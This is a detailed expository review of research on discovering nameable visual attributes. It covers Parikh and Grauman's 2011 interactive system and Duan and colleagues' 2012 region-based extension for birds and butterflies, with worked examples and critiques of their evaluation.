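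Parikh and Grauman used a method from Zhang, Tsang and Kwok (2007), *Maximum Margin Clustering Made Practical*. It guesses the two sides, fits a boundary between them, moves any images that fall on the wrong side, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues found that with a standard support vector machine, this hardly improves on the first guess. When they tried to separate handwritten 3s from 9s, starting with 19.46% of the digits in the wrong group, repeated training changed little. A support vector machine doesn't penalise points for being far from the boundary on their own side, so most end up far away, and moving one to the other side would then add a large penalty. Zhang and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with |f(*x*) − *y*|, which also penalises a point for being too far on the correct side. This keeps points closer to the boundary, so they can change sides more easily.

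The clustering ignores class labels, so it can split a class between the two sets. Suppose 150 of the 200 coast images and 60 of the 200 highway images fall on the left. Parikh and Grauman "purify" the sets by moving all the coast images to the left and all the highway images to the right. They then train an ordinary support vector machine to separate the two sets.

Purifying the sets makes the candidate better at separating the classes but may make it harder to name. For example, the clustering might have divided the images by brightness, with most coasts on the bright side and most highways on the dark side, which people could easily name. After purification, the classifier also has to separate dark coasts from bright highways, and the best boundary may combine brightness with several other measurements. Parikh and Grauman did not compare how often people could name splits before and after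 this step, so its effect on nameability is unknown.

The finished candidate gives a value to every image, including images of classes outside the group. For example, a boundary between coasts and highways may put forest images on both sides. Parikh and Grauman see this as an advantage over tables that give each class a single value per attribute, since some cows are spotted and others aren't. The classifier also has a soft margin, so even some coast images may fall on the highway side.

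Each group of classes yields one candidate boundary in each feature space, and the program never proposes the same one twice. Eight classes form 247 groups of two or more, so there are at most 247 candidates for each dataset and feature space. If people reject the candidate for coast and highway, the program can separate those two classes only with a candidate from a larger group or another feature space. "Unnameable" in these experiments therefore describes the particular boundaries that the program produced. There may be a nameable boundary between coasts and highways that it never proposed.

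### Predicting whether people can name a split

Asking people about every candidate would waste much of their time. *Automatic and Quantitative evaluation of attribute discovery methods* (2016) assumes that a worker needs about two minutes to judge one discovered attribute from example images. At that rate, one person would need more than eight hours to judge 247 candidates, and would spend much of that time on splits with no name.

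Parikh and Grauman therefore had the program learn from earlier answers. They assumed that nameable splits have something in common, and wrote on their conference poster, "There is structure in the visual properties people can name." Seven weights and a bias define a hyperplane in a seven-dimensional feature space, so each split is a point in an eight-dimensional space of possible splits. They assumed that the nameable ones lie close to a few lower-dimensional surfaces in this space. If so, the program can estimate how nameable a new split is from its distance to those surfaces.

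The model of these surfaces is a mixture of probabilistic principal component analysers. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. It gives no probability for a new point, so there is nothing to compare with a threshold. Tipping and Bishop (1999), in *Mixtures of Probabilistic Principal Component Analysers*, added one by assuming that each point *t* arises as

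*t* = *Wx* + μ + ε

where μ is the centre of the group, *x* is a short list of hidden coordinates, *W* converts those coordinates into a position in the full space, and ε is random noise with variance σ² in every direction. If *x* and ε follow normal distributions and the hidden coordinates have unit variance, then *t* also follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and covariance *WW*ᵀ + σ²*I*. It is spread widely along the directions in *W* and only narrowly across them. A mixture adds several of these distributions together, so it can follow a curved surface or several separate ones.

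Parikh and Grauman used five components, each with three hidden coordinates. The points *t* are the hyperplanes of splits that people have already named.

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example with one component, that the named splits lie around a diagonal line, with a variance of 4 along the line and 0.25 across it. A candidate 2 units from the centre along the line has e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, times the density at the centre. Another candidate, also 2 units from the centre but at right angles to the line, has only e^(−8) times the central density. The first is therefore about 1,800 times as likely as the second under the model. The program shows a candidate to people only if its probability is above a threshold, which it sets by cross-validation.

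This model needs examples to start with, so in the experiments the program skipped the prediction until people had named three splits. The centres of five components in an eight-dimensional space have 40 coordinates, but three hyperplanes supply only 24 numbers, so if the program used all five components from the start, its early predictions can't have been well determined. A builder could avoid this by starting with attributes already known to be nameable. Parikh and Grauman suggest that these could come from other images, but the attributes would have to be defined on the same features. Compression by linear discriminant analysis gives different dimensions for animals and scenes, so a hyperplane from one dataset can't be used in the other. Parikh and Grauman leave a universal model of nameability to future work.

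The model doesn't use the names. If one person calls a split "green" and another calls it "leafy", both answers count equally as evidence that the split is nameable. A program working with one person could also adapt to the kinds of properties that person likes to name.

Parikh and Grauman recognise that if the first named splits all concern colour, such a model may lead the program to keep proposing similar ones. They argue that a mixture of several subspaces lets the program accept points between the known examples, and that step 2 encourages variety because each new candidate has to separate classes that are hard to tell apart using the existing attributes. A builder can also lower the threshold to let more candidates through.

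The second reply is convincing for near-copies of an existing attribute, since those would do little to reduce the remaining confusion. It is weaker for new kinds of property. The search may well propose one, but if it lies far from every named split, the program discards it before anyone can name it, so the mistake is never corrected. Lowering the threshold would let some of these candidates through, but the program would also ask people about more splits that have no name. Another remedy would be to occasionally show people a candidate that the model rejects.

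Parikh and Grauman had two precedents in mind for the idea that this structure exists. Researchers had used regularities in natural images to help remove haze from photographs, and work on learning several tasks at once had found that good predictors for different tasks resemble one another. Neither precedent shows that people's words should follow a pattern in a classifier's weights. The direct evidence is that the model predicted nameability better than chance on splits left out of its training.

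That test may have been easier than it looks. With only eight classes, many of the 247 groups differ by a single class, and their hyperplanes may be almost identical. If the program leaves out one split but keeps a nearly identical one with the same answer, it can predict correctly without learning anything general about what people name. Leaving out similar splits together would have tested the assumption more strictly.

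### Showing a split as a collage

A hyperplane has no appearance, so people have to work out what it measures from example photographs. Parikh and Grauman wanted to show only what changes as one moves straight across the hyperplane, because a few random images from each side would differ in too many other ways.

A linear classifier's answer depends only on an image's position along *w*, the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane. In *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers*, Golland therefore proposed changing an example along *w*, and keeping everything else the same, to see what a classifier has learned. Golland also showed how to approximate this direction for classifiers with curved boundaries. Golland was comparing the shape of the hippocampus, a part of the brain, in people with and without schizophrenia, and could deform the outline of a real hippocampus in the required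 direction. Parikh and Grauman had no comparable way to alter a photograph, so they looked for existing photographs that differed along *w* and were similar in other respects.

The program measures each training image's signed distance from the hyperplane and keeps a range that covers 95% of the images, which removes extreme cases. It divides this range into 15 bins of equal width. From each bin, it takes the three images closest to the median in all the other directions of the feature space. It arranges these images in a collage of 3 rows and 15 columns that runs from one side of the split to the other. The image borders go from dark to bright across the collage, and fading bars above and below it mark where the images cross the boundary.

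For a split that follows greenness, an ideal collage would go from grey scenes to green ones while the layout stayed about the same. The actual collage can fall short of this because it has only 45 of the 1,600 training images and may miss the examples that would have made the property clear. Bins at the ends of the range, where the property should be easiest to see, usually have fewer images to choose from, so the three closest to the median may still be unusual in other respects.

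A collage can also suggest a property that the classifier doesn't use. The program keeps constant only the properties its features measure, and a colour histogram contains no information about layout. If the greenest images happen to be forests and the greyest happen to be streets, people will see a change from open roads to dense trees as well as from grey to green. They may name either change, and they can't tell from the collage which one the classifier uses.

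Parikh and Grauman acknowledge that the collage loses information and that people may be unable to find a property in it. They reply that the sampling isolates the relevant direction by design, and report that other ways of choosing the images gave very similar collages. They also cite Oliva and Torralba, whose observers reliably sorted scenes by properties such as openness. But those observers chose their own criteria, which is easier than recovering an algorithm's criterion from a collage, and for some splits there may be nothing to recover. Parikh and Grauman's last reply, and the most useful in practice, is that someone building a system can show each collage to several people and ask how obvious the property is.

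### Asking for a name

In the experiments, Parikh and Grauman showed each collage to 20 Mechanical Turk workers, who had to name the property that changed from left to right and say whether it increased or decreased. Under the instructions, a property could be a colour, a layout or a "general feel", but not the name of an object, scene or animal. Without this rule, many workers would probably have written "forest" for a split with forests at one end, naming a class instead of an attribute.

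The workers also rated how obvious the property was, from 1 for "very subtle" to 4 for "obvious". Parikh and Grauman counted a split as named if the average rating was at least 3. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision*, a 2016 survey, describes annotators as either naming a split or stating that it is not nameable. The interactive system worked this way, but the online workers had no "unnameable" button. Parikh and Grauman left it out because they wanted workers to search for a pattern every time and feared that many would press it immediately.

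As a result, the experiments measured nameability by how obvious a property seemed, though people usually, but not always, agree on a name for an obvious property. If twenty workers all found a change obvious but each wrote a different word for it, the split would still count as named. This is enough for training the nameability model, which needs only a yes or no. It works less well for recognising a new class from a description, where the person who writes "rugged" has to mean the same thing as the person who gave the attribute that name.

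In the opposite case, people can see a property but have no word for it. Melenhorst, Menendez Blanco and Larson (2014), in *A Crowdsourcing Procedure for the Discovery of Non-Obvious Attributes of Social Image*, criticise Parikh and Grauman for assuming that people can name the most important aspects of an image. Someone who has never heard of minimalism can still order photographs of living rooms from minimalist to homely. The obviousness rating partly allows for this, since such a person could type a clumsy phrase and still give the split a 4. But many people who can't find the right word will probably conclude that the property is subtle.

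Melenhorst and colleagues also object that the workers saw the images without any context. In their own study, workers imagined choosing stock for a small fashion shop, looked at three photographs of clothing, and explained in two or three sentences how the items were alike or different. Such context can bring out properties that depend on what something is for. It would be hard to use in Parikh and Grauman's system, because each answer has to describe a particular boundary in the feature space, and a remark about what suits a shop's customers may not match any boundary.

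When a person names a split, the program runs its classifier over all the training images and records the results as the values of the new attribute, so one typed word replaces 1,600 separate labels. But nobody checks those labels. If a worker calls a boundary "open", the program treats every image on that side as open, including any that the worker would have called closed. Kovashka and Grauman note that "open" can describe a door that is ajar, a stretch of countryside or a shoe that leaves the toes bare. The program doesn't move the boundary to fit the word, though it could have corrected some mismatches by asking people to check a few of the new labels and retraining the classifier on their answers.

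Parikh and Grauman collected people's answers before running the loop. This was possible because each group of classes gives one candidate, so they could generate all 247 candidates for each combination of the two datasets and two descriptors. With 20 workers per collage, that made 19,760 answers for the animals and scenes. Whenever the loop needed a person's decision, the program looked up the average rating.

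Parikh and Grauman argue that the results are the same as in live use because only the decision to accept or reject a split affects the next round. This is true if the live annotator would make the same decisions as the average of 20 workers. A single person would be less consistent, and might also become tired or start to favour certain words. Collecting every answer in advance also let them check the candidates that the nameability model would have discarded, because they had ratings for those too.

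## What people could name, and what accuracy it cost

The online workers in Parikh and Grauman's experiments found most of the proposed splits at least "somewhat obvious". Recognition of new images was usually more accurate with vocabularies of named splits than with vocabularies of hand-listed attributes, but less accurate than with vocabularies that also kept the unnamed splits.

The ratings cover 247 candidates for each of four combinations: scenes or animals, with either Gist or colour as the descriptor. Because Parikh and Grauman had collected the ratings in advance, they could test the full system and the competing methods on identical answers, whereas a live annotator would have remembered the collages from the previous run. They ran each method ten times and measured accuracy on 100 new images per class.

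### How obvious the splits looked

The workers' ratings came out as follows (the missing 1% is due to rounding):

| Rating | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 1, "very subtle" | 4% |
| 2, "somewhat subtle" | 19% |
| 3, "somewhat obvious" | 44% |
| 4, "obvious" | 32% |

About three quarters of the answers were on the obvious side, but the share of candidates that counted as nameable could differ, because Parikh and Grauman judged each candidate by its average rating from 20 workers, with a cut-off of 3. The percentages in the table give an overall average of about 3.05, so close to the cut-off that slightly stricter or more generous workers could have moved many candidates from one group to the other.

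Even the exact wording of the rule may matter. The conference paper requires an average above 3, while Parikh and Grauman's supplement also accepts an average of exactly 3. They report that the standard deviation of workers' ratings exceeded 0.25 in only 3% of cases, which their poster describes as workers being "similarly confident" 97% of the time. On a four-point scale, a standard deviation below 0.25 means that at least 19 of the 20 workers gave the same rating. Many candidates would then average exactly 3, which should otherwise be fairly rare with 20 ratings each, and the two rules would give very different results.

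Such close agreement would be very unusual for online workers judging a collage of 45 photographs. Perhaps Parikh and Grauman rescaled the ratings from 0 to 1 before they calculated the spread. In that case, the limit of 0.25 corresponds to 0.75 points on the original scale. All the answers pooled have a standard deviation of about 0.82, so a spread within 0.75 would be only weak evidence that workers agreed about individual candidates.

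### What the workers wrote

On average, about 12 of the 20 workers gave the same word for each of the 50 most obvious candidates, compared with about 6 for the 50 subtlest. The obviousness rating is therefore somewhat related to naming, at least at the extremes. But even for the most obvious candidates, about 8 workers in 20 chose a different word, and someone describing a new class from memory might well do the same.

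The agreement of six workers on the subtlest splits is harder to interpret, because several people looking at pictures of forests may type "green" whatever the split measures. A control, such as a collage of the photographs in random order, would have shown how often workers agree on a word, or call a property obvious, when there is no property to find.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, ran a control of this kind on a later test of whether people understand neural network features. In that test, people see images that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. The control replaced the strongly activating examples with uninformative ones. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another. They could sometimes eliminate the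 wrong answer without knowing what the feature was.

Colin and colleagues asked people to describe features of six networks and to rate their confidence in each description. Confidence correlated at only 0.34 with how well the description fitted the images, and at 0.30 with how closely different people's descriptions agreed. The network whose features people described most confidently had the lowest agreement. Although confidence in a description is not quite the same as how obvious a property is, these results are a reason to be careful with the 2011 ratings, especially for candidates near the cut-off.

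The words varied widely. Some named plain visual properties, such as "spotted", "green", "congested" and "thick fur". Others, such as "endangered", "unfriendly" and "educational establishments", named things a classifier can't measure from Gist or colour features. One worker labelled a colour-based split of the animals "long-neck". A colour histogram doesn't record shape, so the classifier was probably responding to the colours of giraffes and their surroundings.

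Parikh and Grauman also used the named splits to describe a zebra, an animal that was not in the training set. The program described it as "black", "white" and "long-neck". The description lacked "striped", and none of the eight training animals has stripes. A vocabulary that separates the known classes can therefore lack the most important word for a new one.

### More names for the same effort

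To test the nameability model, Parikh and Grauman compared the full system with a version that proposed the most discriminative candidate in each round without estimating whether people could name it. Both versions ran for up to 25 proposals and kept only the splits that people named.

After the same number of proposals, the full system had collected more names and recognised new images more accurately. The same happened when the program alternated between Gist and colour, and in a smaller test by Parikh and Grauman on the faces of six celebrities. The gain in accuracy was not guaranteed, because the model could have discarded useful splits that people would have named.

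The comparison shows that the model saves annotators time, since an annotator willing to look at every candidate would not need it. It does not show that nameable splits are more useful than others, because neither version could use the unnamed ones.

The model's predictions were better than chance for all four combinations, and people accepted more of the proposals that it classified as nameable. Parikh and Grauman give both results only as bar charts with no marks above 70% on their scales, so the predictions were far from perfect and people still rejected a good share of the proposals. The model also gives only a yes or no for each split, which, as *Automatic and Quantitative evaluation of attribute discovery methods* points out, is not enough to measure how meaningful a whole vocabulary is.

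### Hand-listed attributes and the exception in Gist space

In a second comparison, Parikh and Grauman tested the discovered vocabulary against attributes that people had listed in advance. For the animals, they took the 85 attributes of Animals with Attributes and removed those with the same value for all eight animals, which left 54. They built the comparison vocabulary by adding these one at a time in random order. With equal numbers of attributes, the discovered vocabulary was significantly more accurate with both Gist and colour descriptors.

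One reason is that the list was not made for photographs. Parikh and Grauman's poster shows that it includes "strong", "swims" and "hibernate", which, like "smelly", are hard to detect directly in a photograph. The comparison also favoured the discovered attributes because the program chose each discovered split to reduce the recogniser's current confusion, but chose from the hand-made list at random. Choosing listed attributes by the same rule would have shown how much of the advantage came from searching the feature space and how much from better selection.

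For the scenes, the list had six properties that Oliva and Torralba's observers had used to sort pictures: natural, open, perspective, size, diagonal plane and depth. A computer vision expert who was not involved in the study decided which scene classes had each property. The discovered attributes were again more accurate with the colour descriptor, but the hand-listed properties were more accurate with Gist.

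Parikh and Grauman had expected this exception, because Gist was designed to capture these properties. Most of Oliva and Torralba's observers used openness and naturalness, while 59% used depth, 53% perspective, 47% size and 41% diagonal planes. Oliva and Torralba then looked for image measurements that could estimate such properties. For example, man-made scenes contain mostly horizontal and vertical edges, while natural ones have more texture and undulating contours. Gist records the directions of edges, so a classifier can use it to detect naturalness. A colour histogram doesn't record edges, and perspective and depth are not easy to recover from it.

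In this case the words came first and the features followed, whereas Parikh and Grauman's system takes the features as fixed and looks for words that fit them. The accuracy lost by requiring names therefore depends partly on the choice of features, and a builder who can change the features may be able to reduce the loss.

### The gap to all-candidates accuracy

Parikh and Grauman also plotted the accuracy of a recogniser that used every discovered split, named or not. They called this the upper bound and described the gap below it as the "compromise" a system makes to be able to describe what it sees. The gap is the study's most direct evidence that the unnamed splits carried useful information.

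The size of the gap can only be read off the curves, because Parikh and Grauman give no accuracies as numbers. The scales of their charts indicate the general level:

| Images and descriptor | Marked range of the accuracy scale |
|---|---|
| Animals, colour | 20–35% |
| Animals, Gist | 20–60% |
| Animals, both | 20–60% |
| Scenes, colour | 20–40% |
| Scenes, Gist | 20–80% |
| Scenes, both | 20–80% |

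Guessing among eight classes would give an accuracy of 12.5%. With colour alone, the recogniser misclassified most of the animals even when it used the full set of candidates. Keeping only named splits can't have lowered accuracy there by much more than 15 points, because the whole scale covers little more than that. For scenes described by Gist, the loss could have been larger, because the scale covers a wider range.

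Part of the accuracy gap comes from the number of attributes. The all-candidates vocabulary keeps every split the search finds, while the named vocabulary drops some, so the more accurate recogniser also has more attributes.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a program divides eight classes at random into two groups of four, and the classifier for each split never makes a mistake. Any two classes then have a 4/7 chance of being on different sides. After *m* independent splits, the chance that they are still together is (3/7)ᵐ. The eight classes form 28 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that remain mixed is

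28 × (3/7)ᵐ

With six splits, this is about 0.2 pairs. If only three have names and a builder keeps just those, it is about 2.2. The builder loses accuracy even though the named and unnamed splits are equally useful by design. A gap like the one Parikh and Grauman found could therefore appear whether the unnamed splits were better than the named ones, worse, or no different. To tell these cases apart, they would have had to compare named and unnamed sets of the same size.

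### Were the most useful splits unnameable?

Parikh and Grauman wrote that nameability and discrimination "appear to be at odds", and explained that neither guarantees the other. This is a weaker claim than the common summary of this period makes. Kovashka and Grauman likewise wrote in 2015 that there is "no guarantee" that splits found from the bottom up will correspond to a nameable property.

Some useful splits had no name, and such splits seem to have been common. The best evidence comes from the version of the system without a nameability model, which always proposed the most discriminative candidate it could find. In a separate test, Parikh and Grauman confirmed that their search was good at finding such candidates, because splits of the currently confused classes raised accuracy faster than splits of two random classes, four random classes or all eight. The charts for the animals and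 scenes show at most 15 named attributes for 25 proposals. The version without the model collected fewer names than the full system, so people left roughly 40% or more of its proposals unnamed.

This supports the word "often" in the summary, but it doesn't show that the most useful splits were harder to name than the rest. That depends on how many of the less useful splits people could name. The average rating over the whole pool was close to the cut-off, so many of the less useful splits may have failed to meet it too. If people could name about half of the splits in each group, usefulness and nameability would be unrelated.

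Parikh and Grauman had collected the ratings needed to check this, but they did not rank the candidates by usefulness and look at how the ratings changed along the ranking. One could stop the program after a few rounds, calculate how much each remaining candidate would add to accuracy, and check whether the candidates that would add more have lower ratings. The test would need repeating at several stages, because a split's usefulness depends on the attributes already in the vocabulary. For example, a second split based on greenness adds very little after the first.

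In Gist space, six properties that people had named before the search began were more discriminative than the named splits the program found. This exception counts somewhat against the summary, but it doesn't settle the question either, because Parikh and Grauman did not compare those six properties with the unnamed splits.

### How the design affected the answer

The wording of the rating scale probably made the splits look more nameable than they were. The lowest option, "very subtle", implies that a property exists, so the 4% of answers in that category don't measure how often workers saw none. Workers also had a reason to sound sure, since Melenhorst and colleagues report that online workers often worry that a requester will reject their answers, particularly to open-ended questions. The cut-off of 3 partly corrects for this, because a few generous ratings were not enough for a candidate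 to pass. However, Parikh and Grauman did not test the cut-off against a separate measure of nameability, such as whether a second group of workers could use the word to sort new images.

The search uses descriptors compressed to seven numbers, so the "upper bound" applies only to splits of the compressed data. The search would miss a better split of the original 512 Gist measurements, with or without a name.

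The compression also makes the splits overlap. If seven named splits have linearly independent vectors *w*, their seven values of f(*x*) are enough to recover *x* exactly, and so to calculate the value of every other split in the same space. The unnamed splits would then add no information. They could still help in the 2011 system because its attributes were binary, recording which side of a boundary an image was on but not how far away it was. Each extra boundary restored some of the lost detail. Some of the measured loss of accuracy may therefore come from reducing the values to yes or no, and a builder could try to recover it by passing the distances to the second stage.

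The results come from small sets of classes, so it is hard to say how far they extend. Parikh and Grauman deliberately chose eight animals that shared some properties but were distinct, and did not try any others. People can easily see several differences between a giant panda and a lion, so a program that loses one split can often use another. Two species of sparrow have fewer visible differences, and these may be harder to put into words, so losing the unnamed splits could reduce accuracy more.

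*PACO*, a later study of similar objects, found many differences that people could not name, but little need for them. While choosing attributes, researchers showed people pairs of objects of the same kind, such as two mugs, and asked how they differed in colour, shape, material, reflectance and pattern. Three people described each of the 106 pairs for every kind of object. More than half of the differences in shape included something that people could not name.

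The researchers then built a vocabulary greedily, adding at each step the attribute that distinguished the most new pairs. The benefit levelled off at about 40 attributes. The final vocabulary of 55 could distinguish 98% of the pairs, though it included no attributes for shape. Colour alone distinguished at least 75%. These figures come from people's descriptions, so they include only differences people could see, and a classifier might not detect all of them.

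## Naming local features of birds and butterflies

Two warblers may differ only in the colour of the belly. This difference barely changes the descriptors that Parikh and Grauman used in 2011, because they cover the whole image. If the belly fills 3% of a photograph, changing it from white to yellow moves only 3% of the pixels to other bins of a colour histogram, whereas replacing background leaves with sky moves far more. Gist records roughly where things are on a grid, but Wah and colleagues note that the birds in their dataset may be flying, swimming or partly hidden by branches, so the belly is not always in the same cell.

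In 2012, Duan and colleagues, including Parikh and Grauman, adapted the interactive system to attributes found in one region of the image, such as "white belly". The program still finds classes that the current attributes don't separate, proposes candidate attributes, and keeps the ones that a person names. But it now works on two species at a time and builds each candidate from small regions of the photographs.

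### Choosing one region in every image

Each training image comes with a species label and a box around the animal, but no attribute labels. One program divides the image into overlapping regions at several scales, and another discards the background, which leaves about 100 to 150 regions in most images. Duan and colleagues assume that an attribute occupies at most one region per image, so a candidate attribute consists of one region chosen from each image.

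One of the two species is the target and the other is the comparison. The program looks for regions that resemble one another across images of the target species and differ from the regions chosen in the comparison species. It can't try every combination, because 30 training images of each species with 100 regions per image give 100⁶⁰, or 10¹²⁰, possible combinations.

The program instead uses a conditional random field, a model that gives every combination of choices an "energy", which is lower for better combinations:

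E(*L*) = Σᵢ φ(lᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ ψ(lᵢ, lⱼ)

Here lᵢ is the region chosen in image *i*, and *L* is the whole set of choices. The unary term φ scores each region separately:

φ(lᵢ) = −yᵢ *w* · f(lᵢ)

The vector f(lᵢ) describes the region's colour, contours, size, shape and position, and yᵢ is +1 for the target species and −1 for the comparison species. The weights *w* belong to a linear support vector machine that separates the regions of the two species. The energy is low when this classifier places a region on the correct side of its decision boundary and far from it.

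The pairwise term ψ compares the regions chosen in two images, and its form depends on which species they show:

| Species in the two images | ψ |
|---|---|
| Both target | α⁺ · *D* + β⁺ |
| One of each | α⁻ · *D* + β⁻ |
| Both comparison | β⁰ |

*D* lists the distances between the two regions, one for each type of feature. The α values are weights and the β values are constants. For colour, contour, size and shape, the weights in α⁺ cannot be negative and those in α⁻ cannot be positive. The model therefore penalises differences within the target species and rewards differences between the species, but it doesn't require regions from the comparison species to look alike.

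Position works differently. Its weight is positive in both α⁺ and α⁻, so the model prefers regions in about the same place in both species. An invented example shows why this matters. Species A has a white belly and brown wings, and species B has a yellow belly and brown wings. There are two photographs of A, the target, and one of B. The colour distance is 0.1 between two regions of the same colour, 0.8 between white and yellow, 0.9 between white and brown, and 0.7 between yellow and brown. The belly and wing are 0.5 apart in position, and every weight is +1 or −1. Leaving out the unary term and the constants, and counting each pair of photographs once, the energies are:

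| Region in A / region in B | Colour, within A | Colour, A against B | Position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belly / belly | 0.1 | −1.6 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Belly / wing | 0.1 | −1.8 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| Wing / belly | 0.1 | −1.4 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Wing / wing | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |

The best choice is the belly in both species, which a person could describe as white in one and yellow in the other. Without the position term, the model would compare A's white belly with B's brown wing, because those colours differ slightly more. However, the model measures position in pixels from the edge of the photograph, so it also penalises comparing the two bellies if one bird is higher in the frame.

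### Five candidates at once

The best choice of regions may have no name when the second or third best does. The program therefore searches for five candidates together, by adding up their energies and including a penalty for overlap. For two regions *l* and *l*′ that different candidates use in the same image, the penalty is

δ(*l*, *l*′) = σ · area(*l* ∩ *l*′) / area(*l* ∪ *l*′)

If two regions each cover 200 pixels and share 100, the fraction is 100/300, or one third. Duan and colleagues warn that without this term the five candidates could be very similar, since slight variations on the most discriminative region are also discriminative.

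The program learns the weights from the chosen regions and uses those weights to choose regions, so it alternates between the two steps. It starts with random regions and trains a support vector machine on them for each candidate. It then adjusts the pairwise and overlap weights so that the correct species labels have lower energy than incorrect ones, by a margin that grows with the number of mislabelled images. It uses the new weights to choose new regions, then repeats the process. This usually settles after three to five rounds and takes a few minutes. In one example, the chosen regions settled on a bird's red head after three rounds.

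To detect the attribute in a new photograph, the program keeps the training regions fixed and finds the region and label that give the lowest energy. If the label matches the target species, the program reports that the attribute is present and marks the region. The photograph can show any species, so an attribute learned from one pair can help separate other pairs.

### A recommender based on consistent parts

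In the basic version, a person first sees whichever of the five candidates would most improve a nearest-neighbour classifier on validation images. If the person can't name it, the program shows the next best. If the person can't name any of the five, the program moves on to another pair of species without reducing the confusion between the first two.

Duan and colleagues added a recommender that ranks candidates by how likely people are to accept them. It divides the animal's outline into a 2 × 2 grid, measures how much the chosen region overlaps each cell, and averages each overlap over the images of the target species. A classifier uses these four averages, along with the mean and standard deviation of the regions' areas, and learns from the candidates that people have already accepted or rejected.

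The recommender is based on the theory that people find a candidate meaningful if it falls on the same part of the object in every image. Most of the overlap is in the top left cell if the region is always the head of a bird facing left, but it spreads over several cells if the region falls on the tail in one photograph and the throat in the next. The averages are a crude measure of this consistency, because when birds face both ways, a head region alternates between the two upper cells, and so can a region that shifts along the back.

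The 2011 model learned where named hyperplanes lie in a feature space, without a theory of why people could name them. The recommender is based on a testable explanation. Its six numbers mean the same thing for any object, so a recommender trained on birds could be tried on butterflies, although Duan and colleagues did not test this.

But the numbers contain no information about colour, pattern or shape. A plain white belly and an indescribably mottled one would receive the same score if their regions had the same positions and sizes. The unnameable shape differences in the *PACO* study also suggest that knowing where to look is not always enough to name a difference.

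With the recommender, the system collected more named attributes and reached higher accuracy for the same number of proposals. This result supports using the recommender to save effort, but is weaker evidence for the theory. Duan and colleagues did not test the four position numbers and the two size numbers separately, so the recommender may have learned mainly that people prefer regions of a certain size.

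Later researchers measured the consistency of parts without asking people. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, studied networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with learned examples, called prototypes. They drew a box around the place where each prototype responded most strongly and checked which of the 15 annotated bird parts it contained. They counted a prototype as consistent if the box contained the same part in a large enough share of the images of its species. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) objects that the usual threshold of 80% is arbitrary, and that a prototype can pass while being associated with the wrong part, because the dataset annotates only some parts.

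Huang and colleagues found that more consistent networks also tended to be more accurate, so recognisable parts and accuracy need not conflict. But *OPAL* (2026) reports that removing two components from its network lowered consistency markedly but accuracy on the bird dataset only slightly. A network can therefore classify birds about as well with parts that people would find harder to recognise.

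### What the workers saw and wrote

The experiments used about 1,500 images of 25 bird species from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset and 832 images of 10 butterfly species. Duan and colleagues divided the birds into three groups: ten random species, five species of warbler, and the ten species that a classifier using whole-image colour and Gist had recognised worst. They again collected people's answers in advance.

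Ten Mechanical Turk workers saw each candidate as a set of photographs with a spotlight on the chosen region. The spotlight's edge was blurred because the region's exact outline depends on the segmentation program. Workers named the part, such as "belly", and added a descriptive word, such as "white". They then rated their confidence from 1 ("no idea", an option the 2011 scale lacked) to 4 ("very confident"). A candidate counted as nameable if their average rating was above 3.

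Unlike the 2011 collages, which showed both sides of the split, the photographs showed only the target species. Workers could therefore say what the highlighted regions had in common without knowing how they differed from those of the other species. If the program separates two species by the size of a white patch that both have, workers may confidently write "white belly" and miss the difference.

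People who were confident in their answers also sometimes disagreed, even about which part was highlighted. For one candidate that Duan and colleagues show, the answers included "leg", "tail" and "belly", along with "black", "thin" and "long".

Duan and colleagues don't report what share of the proposed attributes people could name, but their charts allow a rough estimate. The scale for named attributes is marked up to 50 for each group of species, and the scale for proposals is marked up to 140 for the ten hardest birds, 100 for the random birds and the butterflies, and 80 for the warblers. If the slower version of the system needed about that many proposals to collect 50 names, people named between a third and three fifths of what it proposed.

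### Accuracy with and without names

Duan and colleagues compared their system, without the recommender, with three alternatives. The first used the bird dataset's hand-listed attributes. The second, "discriminative only", took the most discriminative candidate for each pair of species and removed the unnamed ones at the end. The third kept every discriminative candidate, named or not, to give the all-candidates accuracy.

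The system was significantly more accurate than the hand-listed attributes on all three groups of birds, and than "discriminative only" on the birds and the butterflies. Both results held with a support vector machine and with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The butterflies had no hand-listed comparison because that dataset has no attribute labels. According to *Leeds Butterfly Dataset* (2023), it does include descriptions of each species from an online nature guide, which could have supplied a list of words.

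The results appear only as curves, but the scales show the general level:

| Species | Accuracy from guessing | Marked range of the accuracy scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hardest birds | 10% | 12–22% |
| Ten random birds | 10% | 15–35% |
| Five warblers | 20% | 20–55% |
| Ten butterflies | 10% | 10–60% |

For the ten hardest birds, the recogniser was wrong about three quarters of the time or more, even when it used every candidate. Requiring names can't have lowered accuracy there by much more than 10 points, since the scale covers little more than that. Most of the errors must have come from the regions, the features or the classifier.

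The interactive system does better than "discriminative only" because it asks for names earlier. By the time a program that removes unnamed candidates at the end does so, it has already treated some species as separated because of them and moved on to other pairs. The interactive system can immediately replace a failed candidate with another for the same pair. As in 2011, this comparison doesn't show whether named candidates are more useful than unnamed ones.

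The all-candidates curve is more informative than in 2011 because the charts plot accuracy against the number of attributes, so a reader can compare a named vocabulary with an equally large one chosen without regard to names. Duan and colleagues call the difference the "price paid for semantics", but a difference would appear even if usefulness and nameability were unrelated. Suppose people accept each candidate with a probability of one half, however useful it is. The best of the five is then available only half the time, and otherwise the program must use the second best or worse. Duan and colleagues did not report how often people accepted the first, second and later candidates in each group of five, which would show whether the best ones were especially hard to name.

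As in 2011, the hand-listed attributes may not have been a strong baseline. The charts go up to about 50 attributes, and Duan and colleagues don't explain how they chose these from the dataset's 312.

### How reliable the detectors were

When a worker's phrase matched an attribute on the experts' list, Duan and colleagues could check the detector against the dataset's own labels. They used equal numbers of images with and without the attribute, so guessing would score 50%. They gave these examples:

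| Attribute | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Red eye | 83.3% |
| Red forehead | 75.7% |
| Yellow belly | 72.5% |
| White nape | 71.7% |
| Blue wing | 71.2% |
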